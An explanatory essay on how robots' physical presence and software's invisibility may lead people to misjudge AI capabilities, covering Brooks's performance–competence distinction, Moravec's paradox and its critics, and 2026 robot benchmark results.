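# Physical embodiment and how people misjudge the capabilities of AI

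## Robots, software and the ways to misjudge them

An AI system is embodied when it has a physical body that senses and acts in the world, as a robot does and a chatbot does not. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlling a simulated robot arm. The model opened a drawer to put a bowl inside, then could not reach the bowl because the open drawer was in the way. On 1 December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the same model had broken into the institute's hardest simulated computer network in every run it completed, with its safeguards off and no human help.

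Anyone can understand what went wrong with the drawer, but the break-in happened inside computers, and most people would need an expert to explain what the model had done and why it was hard. This difference may distort what the public and lawmakers believe about the abilities and dangers of AI. It could do so in several ways, some with opposite effects, so it helps to define terms precisely before looking at evidence.

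### What counts as a robot

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a glossary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives engineers an agreed definition of a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. "Actuated" means that motors or similar devices turn energy into motion. "Autonomy" means doing the intended task using the machine's own sensing, without human intervention, and it comes in degrees. A robot doesn't need a face or legs. A welding arm can qualify, and so can the machine that the French startup Gobano Robotics built to pick white towels from a heap and fold them, described in *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026). A humanoid robot is a robot with a body, head and limbs that looks and moves like a human.

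Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, makes it harder to say what counts as a robot. ISO classifies a teleoperated arm as a "robotic device", which does not meet its definition of a robot. But it also allows an autonomous mobile robot to have a remote control, so the same machine may count as a robot when it works alone and only as a robotic device when a person takes over. Neo, a home robot that DeGeurin mentions, attempts laundry and other chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset steers it. An onlooker who does not know about the operator may think the robot is doing the laundry on its own.

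A software system acts only through text, code, images, sound or computer networks. It runs on hardware, usually in a data centre, but it has no limbs and takes up no space in the room.

The same AI model can work as software or control a robot, depending on the equipment it is connected to. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and advertised its skill at computer work. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, as Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. In the set-up used by Zhou and colleagues, the model receives camera images and the arm's position, responds with a movement command, and then receives new images. This repeats until the task is complete or the model reaches its move limit, with no second model trained on robot data in between.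 In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and with the models controlling a simulated robot.

There is no single answer to how capable GPT-6 Astra is. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), a paper on robot learning, the model planned well, and physical execution was the bottleneck. Someone watching the robot arm sees only the combined result, and may have trouble telling whether the planning or the execution failed.

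### What it takes to misjudge an AI

To show that people misjudge AI, a researcher must find a gap between their stated beliefs about a system's ability and its measured ability. If a person expects a robot to succeed in a share *b* of its attempts at a task, and tests show that it succeeds in a share *a*, the person's error is *b* − *a*. The error is positive when the person overrates the robot and negative when they underrate it. For example, if someone expects nine successes in ten attempts and the robot manages four, the error is 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5.

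The subtraction only makes sense if both numbers refer to the same task, measure and date. Gobano's towel-folding robot shows why the measure matters. The company says the robot has a 99.5 percent success rate over an 18-hour shift and works at 68 percent of a human worker's pace, so a visitor may be right to think it dependable but would be wrong to think it as fast as a person. The date matters because abilities change. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported the first model to complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, and by December two models had solved a much harder one. Someone who formed an opinion of AI in spring could be far off by winter, even if they had never seen a robot.

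Much of what people say about AI, such as "robots are creepy" or that they should be banned, cannot be checked against a measured ability. A questionnaire rating of perceived intelligence, meaning how clever or competent a system seems, comes closer, but a score of four out of five is not directly comparable to a success rate. Such ratings are still useful for comparing systems. If two systems have exactly the same ability and people rate the one with a body higher, at least one of the ratings is wrong, though the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

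A gap between a system's perceived and actual abilities does not by itself show that embodiment caused the error. People might underrate software because they last tried a weak version, or overrate it because they believed an advertisement. Attributing the error to embodiment requires a comparison in which the body changes but the ability stays the same, or something reasonably close to that.

### Performance and competence

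Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory until 2007, proposed an explanation for such errors in his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. He argued that when people hear that a robot or an AI system has performed a task, they credit it with the general competence they would expect of a person who did the same. He repeats the passage in a later post, *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, and turns it into a law, adding that the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated".

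Performance here means what somebody saw a system do on one task, on one occasion, in one place. Competence is what they can rely on it to do, including the same task tomorrow, related tasks, and transfer, which is the ability to do a learned task with new objects or in new places. The mistake is to see a machine do X and conclude that it can do Y because a person who can do X can nearly always do Y. That is a good rule for people, but it gives no information about machines.

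Brooks's *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) gives the example of an image-recognition program of the time that could correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that can also say where in the picture the baby is, and would not mistake a grotesque collage of baby parts for a baby. The program could make that mistake. It also had only a vague statistical estimate of where the baby was, and was no use for guiding a robot's reach to pick the baby up.

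However, he sometimes uses "competence" to mean more than reliability. In his other example, chess, programs had outplayed the world champion since 1997, but he still denied that they had human-level competence because they could not explain why a move was good and did not know that they were playing a game. Chess results could not settle whether programs were competent in this broader sense. Tests can only measure competence in the narrower sense of what a system can reliably do.

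Brooks also describes only how people overestimate machines. The same reasoning can lead them to underestimate a machine that fails. If it cannot get a bowl into a drawer, they may conclude that it cannot break into a guarded computer network, because a person that inept could hardly do so. Brooks may have underestimated machines himself. In a later post, he insists that language models "cannot reason at all", which is hard to reconcile with models that find routes into a network that its builders never planted.

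An AI system's performance can also depend on human work that observers don't see. According to Brooks, remote staff were helping driverless cars in San Francisco out of trouble every couple of minutes, and a large retailer's checkout-free shops depended on people in India watching video to work out what customers had taken. Hidden help makes any kind of AI harder to judge, including systems without robots, like the one in these shops, but a moving body perhaps makes it easier to forget to ask about such help.

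Test designers can make their tests more like everyday use. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) includes a prototype test that draws its tasks from what people need done instead of what robots can already do, gives the model no worked examples, and keeps the clock running while the model deliberates. Passing that test would be better grounds for relying on a robot at home than succeeding with unlimited thinking time.

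### Four hypotheses

**The clumsy-robot hypothesis** is that people who see robots fail conclude that AI as a whole, including software, is weak. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a related effect, in which repeated failed forecasts make the news that robots are coming sound like the boy who cried wolf. A Wall Street analyst told *TIME* in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister predicted in 2005 that every household would have a robot by 2020. But this disbelief is about robots, and the hypothesis requires it to spread to systems without bodies. It would be evidence against the hypothesis if people who had just watched a robot drop a cup estimated a chatbot's abilities no lower than people who had watched nothing. It would also be evidence against it if the robot's failure lowered their opinion of software, but no more than another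 program's failure would have, because people would then be generalising from failure whether or not the system had a body.

A smooth or humanlike robot may also lead people to overrate what it can do, an idea called the **polished-robot hypothesis**. Angelica Lim, a computer scientist who used to write AI software for SoftBank's robots, makes this claim in MIT Technology Review's *Robots Aren’t as Smart as You Think* (2017). Her example is an android in a kimono that seemed to take orders by itself in an Osaka café while a hidden person controlled it. Companies still give robots touches of personality. A San Francisco cleaning service, described in CBS News's *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (August 2026), dresses its humanoids in uniforms and gives them names such as Chelsea and Elon. Acrobatics may also mislead people. The investor Stephanie Zhan, quoted in Gordon's *Backflips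 are easy, stairs are hard* (2025), points out that viral robot videos don't show how the company trained the machine or whether it copes outside a controlled setting. Her wider point, that what looks hard is easy for robots and vice versa, is a version of Moravec's paradox.

Three findings would count against the idea that a robot's polish leads people to overrate it. People who had watched a slick demonstration, staged to show what the robot can do, might predict accurately how it would do at tasks they had not seen. They might suspect a trick and guess too low. Or people might overrate an equally able machine in a plain metal box just as much, which would mean that something other than the robot's looks was causing the error.

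**The unseen-software hypothesis** holds that people fail to notice how capable software has become because its most consequential work is out of sight. But some of its work is visible. Chatbot users read the answers for themselves, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with videos of it formatting legal documents and navigating the website of the Texas motor vehicle department. Also, a person who has never thought about whether AI can break into networks has no belief about it, and so no error in the sense of *b* − *a*, until somebody asks for an estimate. It would count against the hypothesis if people's estimates, once asked for, roughly matched test results, or if people underrated software's visible work as badly as its invisible work. It would also count against it if showing people what the software had done did not change their estimates, since the hypothesis implies that seeing the work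 would correct them.

**The fear-of-bodies hypothesis**, which concerns danger more than ability, is that people fear and regulate machines with bodies but overlook the harm AI can do without one. Lim describes how people attribute minds to robots because of how they look, newspapers write of a "robot uprising", and readers get scared. Lim worried that this fear would hold back a useful technology. The claim that people overlook dangers from software as a result is separate and needs its own evidence. It is also reasonable to worry about a robot that can hand a knife to a toddler, as a simulated one did in tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues. The hypothesis is about how much attention each danger gets relative to the other, and it would fail if surveys found people at least as worried about what software can do as about robots, or if legislatures had acted on software harms as early and as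 firmly as on physical ones.

All four could be true together, of different people or of one person on different days. If clumsy robots lower people's estimates and polished ones raise them, the two effects could cancel out, so the average answer in a survey might be about right even though most respondents were wrong.

### Which evidence bears on which hypothesis

Any claim that people overrate or underrate robots and software depends on measurements of what these can do, which supply the *a* in *b* − *a*. The hypotheses also call for different kinds of study. Experiments are best at isolating a cause, because the experimenter can change the body and hold the ability fixed, but they usually measure people's judgments minutes after a single encounter. Surveys cover a whole population but give little evidence of why it thinks as it does. Case histories of demonstrations and laws show what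 lawmakers saw and what they did afterwards, but many other events in between may have influenced them.

| Hypothesis | Most direct evidence | What that evidence can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy robot | Experiments in which people see one system fail and then judge others | Whether the effect lasts, and whether it crosses from robots to software |
| Polished robot | Experiments that vary a robot's looks or smoothness and ask for predictions | Whether a rating of cleverness turns into misplaced reliance |
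| Unseen software | Surveys that ask for estimates of specific abilities, set beside test results; studies of opinion before and after people see software at work | Whether invisibility is the cause, or lack of interest, or out-of-date experience |
| Fear of bodies | Surveys of what people picture and fear; case histories of lawmaking; arguments about whether AI needs a body to do serious harm | Whether a law followed from fear of a body or from injuries, lobbying and existing rules |

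## Moravec's paradox and whether it is true

Moravec's paradox is the claim that what people find hard is easy for machines, and vice versa. If it is true, a robot that drops a cup is no evidence that software is weak, since the paradox implies that clumsy robots will exist alongside brilliant software. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that making them see and move as well as a one-year-old was very hard and perhaps impossible.

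Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, put the paradox more briefly: "easy things are hard". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) presents this alongside Moravec's version. Minsky's explanation, in *The Society of Mind* (1986), was that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 1994 that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

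Minsky's version covers only what people find easy. Moravec compared intelligence tests and board games with seeing and moving. Taken literally, Pinker's version covers every problem, so it is the strongest claim of the three and the easiest to refute.

### Moravec's explanation

Programs of the mid-1960s could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems about as well as a first-year college student. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Moravec recalls in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that the results were a shock, because the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. When he wrote, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but roboticists could still build only a complicated and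 unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. For hundreds of millions of years animals had to see and move well to survive, so large parts of the brain evolved to do both very well. People don't notice how good they are at this, because everyone can do it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it poorly. Moravec's example was William Shanks, who spent several years in the nineteenth century calculating pi by hand to 707 digits and got every digit after the 527th wrong. It is therefore easier to write a chess program that beats people than to build a robot that sees and moves as well as they do.

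He also estimated how much computing power the excellent design would take to copy. The retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion, and engineers have written programs that do similar work. By the figures in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), a retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each:

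100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take around 100 trillion instructions per second. The computers AI researchers used from 1960 to 1990 ran about one million per second, a thousandth of what it would take to match a single retina. On these figures, even a perfect program would have processed images far too slowly to guide a robot.

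The step from retina to brain is rough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec explains that he first scaled up by number of neurons, which gave ten trillion, and that scaling by volume instead made the answer ten times larger. John McCarthy, his adviser, rejected the whole approach. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that existing ideas would be enough for human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power. He thought the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough.

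Computer hardware has since caught up with the brain in processing power. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per second, similar to one H100, a chip that data centres use for AI. Robots can draw on many such chips and still fumble, so a shortage of computing power can't fully explain their difficulties. Erdil concludes that the brain has better algorithms for some tasks, and revises the evolutionary argument to explain which ones.

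In the repaired version, a skill is hard for computers only if natural selection strongly favored improvements in it over a long time. Age alone is not enough, because communication is an old skill too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Evolution also can't have written skills directly into the genes, because a record of the brain's connections would fill about 100 terabytes and the human genome holds roughly 400 megabytes. Instead, it improved the way the brain learns. Erdil expects everyone to end up about equally good at a skill with this history, whereas one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. He therefore predicts that the bigger the gap between the best people and the median person, given equal training, the sooner AI will take over the task.

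One reader objected in a comment on the essay that physical skills also vary enormously, as Olympic gymnasts show, and that walking seems easy only because nobody remembers learning it. Another replied that evolution had shaped people for walking and running, not gymnastics, and that the fastest marathon runner is only about 4.5 times as fast as an ordinary person walking the distance, whereas no amount of extra time would let that person beat a chess champion.

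### Narayanan's objection

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the claim, and that AI researchers believe it because they mostly discuss tasks that fit it. Testing it would require sampling tasks, measuring how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plotting one against the other. Thousands of tasks are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, and programmers handle them routinely without discussing them. Many others are hard for both, such as picking hit songs, predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered ancient scripts. Researchers make almost no progress on these, so they rarely discuss them. That leaves tasks like soccer, which is easy for people and hard for AI, and searching the web, which is hard for people and easy for AI.

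To see how much this could matter, suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 of each kind, and researchers notice only five that are easy for both humans and AI and five that are hard for both.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 25 tasks, of which researchers notice 5 | 25 tasks, all noticed |
| **Hard for people** | 25 tasks, all noticed | 25 tasks, of which researchers notice 5 |

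If *a* tasks are easy for both, *d* are hard for both, and *b* and *c* are the numbers in the two mismatched groups, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI is

*r* = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

For all 100 tasks, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI is (625 − 625) / 2,500 = 0, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. For the 60 tasks that researchers notice, it is (25 − 625) / 900, or about −0.67, which looks like strong support for the paradox.

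The example shows that selective attention could produce the paradox, but not that it did. Moravec's own contrast holds up fairly well, because we can tell without sampling all tasks that the computers of 1990 were better at choosing chess moves than robots were at moving the pieces. Pinker's version is harder to defend, because there is no complete list of problems to sample from. Adding 1,000 tasks that are trivial for both people and AI to the 100 above would raise the correlation from 0 to +0.48.

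O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do, may be the closest thing to a neutral list of tasks. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scores more than 19,000 of its tasks on how open to automation they should be, using Erdil's rule about variation between people and three related ideas. Management, science and engineering jobs were the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs the least. But three AI models assigned the scores from written descriptions, and no AI attempted the tasks. The scores are therefore predictions about the economy based on Moravec's paradox, and testing them would require comparing them with what AI can do.

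### Comparing people and AI task by task

Smaller comparisons have produced mixed results. In software, tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluator METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. The longer a task took a person, the less often the models completed it, and the logarithm of the human time accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in the models' success rate.

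For exam questions, the link between difficulty for humans and difficulty for language models is weak or missing. On most of the question sets in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), human ratings of difficulty had little or no positive correlation with difficulty for models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) treated 21 models as a class of students. Even on a set of questions where human and model difficulty matched better than in knowledge-based exams, more than 90 percent of the models solved about a third of the questions that students found hardest.

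Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, compared how hard 100 puzzles were for people and for AI models. They measured difficulty by how long people took to solve a puzzle and how much reasoning text a model produced before answering. Among puzzles of one type, such as Sudoku, the two measures rose together, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. When they pooled all five types, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for models and easier than average for people. The study measured effort on puzzles that nearly everyone could solve, so its results may not apply to tasks that people or models fail.

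Comparing types of task doesn't always support the paradox either. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models six tests that 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 had taken. Tests that were harder for the children were generally harder for the models too, and this pattern was stronger in the more capable models. The exception was mental rotation, which involves recognising a shape after it has been turned. Every model did about as well on it as guessing. The newest models in the study, such as GPT 5.3, are now well behind the best.

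These results show that neither Pinker's version nor its opposite is a general law. But they all come from tasks done on a screen, and Moravec's contrast was with machines that have to move.

### Other reasons why robots lag

Training data for robots is scarce. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist, says in *Marketing's Paradox*, a newsletter article from the automation trade association A3, that large language models learn from something like "100,000 years' worth" of data and that robots have nothing close to it. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) adds that simulation can't make up the shortage for some robot tasks, such as those that depend on signals from a patient's body. If data is the main limit on progress, robots should improve fastest at the tasks companies record most, regardless of how long ago animals evolved the skill.

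*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) offers some support. Three robot-control models with different designs tried to pick up partly hidden objects in 1,000 simulated scenes. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have succeeded in the same scene about 5.5 times, but this happened 38 times. All three had trained on the same collection of robot recordings, and the paper suggests that the limits of this data explain most of the failures. The overlap is weak evidence for this explanation, because it would also appear if some scenes were harder than others for any robot.

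**Contact** is a separate problem. When a hand grips something, the result depends on friction and on how the object bends or gives. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) reports that simulators reproduce these effects badly. So robots should do well at movements with few and simple contacts, which they can practise in simulation, and badly at fiddly handwork. Goldberg describes this split. He calls the mobility of dancing humanoids "really, really good", but says that dexterity is far behind and that robots will be unable to tie shoelaces or button shirts for a long time. On a simple reading, the evolutionary argument explains this less well, because animals ran long before any of them had hands that could tie a knot, so running should be the harder skill to copy.

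**Physical trials are expensive.** *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) notes that they require hardware, operators, maintenance, safety supervision and someone or something to reset the scene after every attempt. In a roboticists' forum discussion, *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, one contributor estimates that experimenting with a useful two-legged robot costs $100,000 or more, whereas anyone can write software on a $2,000 laptop. The article under discussion also blames a shortage of researchers and investors for robotics' slow progress. If cost is holding robots back, progress should speed up when they get cheaper or attract more investment.

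**Reliability** matters more for a machine that can break things. A robot that gets each step of a 20-step chore right 99 percent of the time completes the whole chore only 82 percent of the time. Software can often succeed with much worse odds. A program that finds a proof in one of every thousand independent attempts has a 99 percent chance of finding it within 5,000, and a checker can discard the failures, but a robot can't undo breaking a glass. This explanation predicts a long wait between an impressive demonstration and a useful product. Moravec complained in 1991 that each new method in robotics produced "simple showcase demonstrations" and then stalled on real problems, and Narayanan notes that Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. The explanation also predicts slow adoption of software where mistakes are serious and hard to catch.

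All of these could be true at once, and Erdil's forecasts already account for data. The difference between them matters because a skill's evolutionary history is fixed, while data, simulators and prices can change within a few years.

### What happened to vision and mathematics

Seeing was one of Moravec's two main examples of a skill that machines lacked. Around 2012, AI suddenly became much better at recognising objects, thanks to deep learning, in which a program with many layers learns from examples. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the science in the 1980s, and that the breakthrough came only when they used graphics chips. By late 2026, little of the old gap remained on questions about pictures. In *HumanVQA* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 28 questions that people got right, while every model in the study correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions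 that people missed.

Vision is an old and highly evolved skill, and it stopped being hard for machines within a few years. This counts against the paradox as a permanent ranking of which skills are hard for machines. Moravec's explanation holds up better. If the ideas for machine vision already existed and the chips did not, he was closer to the truth about vision than McCarthy was.

Mathematics is a harder test of Narayanan's view. He wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved", and that superhuman reasoning might be a myth. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. A week earlier forecasters had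 expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Erdil's prediction held up better, since in December 2024 he had listed the abstract parts of mathematics and science among the work that AI would take over early, ahead of plumbing and surgery.

Narayanan also speculated that abstract reasoning might not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities it rests on in animals. Claude has no body and never learned to walk, so it evidently didn't need those abilities to learn to reason. It may have picked up their results second-hand, though, because it learned from the writing of people who had them.

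Another of his suggestions holds up much better. He proposed that AI reasoning may be limited by a lack of verifiers, meaning automatic ways to tell a good answer from a bad one. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which ones it won, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and find out which are sound. Mathematics used to be more like law, because experts had to read every proof. Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, lets a computer check each step. Yudkowsky likewise concludes that the methods should work for "anything you can definitely test".

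Checking has limits even in mathematics. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Lean can certify that an argument is valid, but it doesn't show whether the argument explains anything or which question to ask next, and those are also parts of research. So Narayanan may still be right about science as a whole, although he was wrong about one of its hardest parts.

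AI tends to progress faster on tasks that it can attempt many times without much time or equipment, and whose results can be checked quickly and reliably. These two conditions predict its progress better than how hard humans find the task. Chess and mathematical proofs meet both, as does breaking into a simulated network, where the intruder either gets in or doesn't. AI can attempt legal work easily, but the results can't be checked quickly. Anyone can see whether a household robot has folded a towel, but each attempt takes time on a physical machine.

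### Whether believing it helps

Moravec's paradox is of little use for predicting dates, as his own forecasts show. In 1991 he expected robots that could climb stairs and handle most objects by 2010, and reasoning programs that would be "quite superhuman" in about 40 years. Progress in reasoning has matched his forecast, at least in mathematics, but the general-purpose robot is many years late, so even Moravec underestimated the difficulty of the physical world.

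Moravec was better at predicting the order of events. In 1998 he compared advancing computers to a flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers did master theorem proving before hand-eye coordination. But he had put conversation and hand-eye coordination at the same height, and chatbots could hold a conversation while robots still struggled with shirt buttons. The paradox is a fair guide to one broad ordering, in which machines master formal reasoning before skilled handling of objects. It doesn't help predict which of two software tasks machines will master first, or how long the gap will last.

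Whether a believer in Moravec's paradox judges AI better than other people depends on what the others believe. The obvious alternative is human projection, which means assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI. Experts have done something like this too. Mitchell quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2016 that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. A believer and someone who projects would each be right on 50 of the 100 tasks in the example above. On the 60 tasks that researchers notice, the believer would be right 50 times and the other person only 10. If news reports and legislative hearings favour the same striking tasks, believers will usually seem well informed. On METR's software tasks, however, they would do worse than people who project.

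The paradox is most useful as protection against the clumsy-robot error, because someone who expects machines' abilities to be uneven is less likely to watch a robot fumble and conclude that software can't find a proof. Moravec described a version of this error in 1998. He wrote that people no longer think of arithmetic by computer as intelligent partly because computers' "demonstrated stupidity in other areas biases our judgment", but he had no experiment to support this.

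A person can have that protection without believing the paradox, by thinking only that a robot's performance is little evidence of what software can do. This weaker belief avoids two mistakes that the paradox can lead to. One is to expect AI to be good at predicting stock prices because people are bad at it. The other is to assume that robots will stay clumsy, which Narayanan calls false comfort. He thinks policymakers should have been working out years ago how to compensate drivers who would lose their jobs to driverless cars. Instead, people are only now reacting, with the cars already on the road, and some want a ban.

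## What robots and software can do in 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works* (February 2026), Rivière and Denain graded robots on 14 tasks for the research group Epoch AI. They counted only robots that sense, decide and act without human control. This excludes most factory robots, which repeat scripted movements or follow an operator. For each task, they took the best robot of any shape and assessed its success rate, its speed compared with a person's, its cost and how well it handled new objects and places. They relied on company demonstrations, research papers, commercial use and interviews with roboticists rather than testing the robots themselves, so many of the success rates come from the firms that make the robots.

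| Grade | What it means | Tasks with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
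| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills, fairly reliably, in controlled places | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the job in the real world, in a small area or with a narrow scope | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially and meet safety and quality standards | Picking warehouse items; manoeuvring underwater |

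None of the six household tasks got past the laboratory grades. (Robot vacuum cleaners, which are common, weren't on the list.)

Warehouse picking got the top grade. Vulcan, a fixed arm that Amazon uses, moves items as different as books and bags of Skittles at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it can't handle one. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99 percent of the time, and possibly 99.9 percent. But a warehouse owner can arrange the building around the robot, and people stay out of the zone where Vulcan works.

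How well robots fold laundry depends on the garment. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts but 75 percent on harder items such as jeans. Its robots took about five times as long as a person on simple items and at least ten times as long on jeans. Another company, DYNA Robotics, reported that its robot did the simpler task of folding napkins for 24 hours without human help, with 99.4 percent success. A Physical Intelligence model also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, which was some evidence that the skill transfers.

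No robot had cleaned a whole kitchen. A humanoid from the Californian company Figure could load and unload a dishwasher about 40 percent more slowly than a person, but it didn't handle forks or knives, and Figure hadn't shown it in a second kitchen. Furniture assembly was further off. The closest attempt was a Berkeley robot that held one type of plank in position while a person drove all the screws.

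Robots that only had to travel were well ahead of robots that had to handle objects. Wheeled robots were delivering restaurant meals to paying customers at roughly 7 kilometres an hour, though they occasionally got stuck in the middle of the road. Rivière and Denain explain the difference by how much error each task allows. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

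Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but a slow robot is still useful if it works while its owner is out. The main obstacle was transferring skills to new tasks and settings. Most demonstrations showed robots that had trained for one task in one setting, and the report advises assuming that skills won't transfer unless a company has shown that they do.

### Robots since February

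In September, Figure tested humanoid robots running its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that the robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. They completed 56 percent of the trials, as Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Without its preliminary training on recordings of human behaviour, the same model completed 9 percent.

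Tidying counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure, according to the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The robots had practised all three chores elsewhere, so the test measured whether they could do them in new rooms with new objects, not whether they could learn a new chore. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 爱范儿, reports 237 successes in 420 trials, which only equalled the success rate of Figure's previous model, Helix 02, in a single place where the company had first collected training data. Matching that rate in strangers' homes is real progress, but the robots still failed in more than 40% of trials.

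The American start-up Sunday published results for its wheeled robot Memo on 4 December. Memo had folded 1,860 garments in 121 sessions in 20 homes that were new to it, with no extra training, as 周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. It worked without remote operation for 99.8 percent of the time. A robot can fold a shirt badly without anyone taking over, so this percentage isn't a success rate. It can't be compared with Figure's 56 percent, which counts finished chores and covers bed-making and tidying as well as folding.

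Folding laundry has arguably moved from "validated in lab" to "pilot deployment" under Epoch's definitions, since Memo is working in real homes on a small scale, but the whole job of doing the laundry has not. No robot can yet reliably carry the basket, sort the clothes, load and empty the machine, and then hang, fold and iron everything, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026).

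Companies are already selling robots for housework. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco firm that is betting on humanoids to clean cluttered homes, though the experts CBS News consulted in August thought wider adoption would take years. Buyers of the $20,000 Neo robot can book a remote expert to supervise it through unfamiliar chores.

Factories suit humanoid robots better. BMW reports that in a ten-month pilot in 2025, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. BMW put up extra safety barriers and improved the plant's 5G coverage for the pilot.

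### How a robot video can mislead

Few people read test results, but many watch videos. Tony Zhao, Sunday's chief executive, complained in July that viewers usually can't know how many attempts a robot needed or what the conditions were, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). Zhao has a product to sell, but the arithmetic supports the complaint. If a robot succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, the chance that at least one of *n* takes works is

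1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

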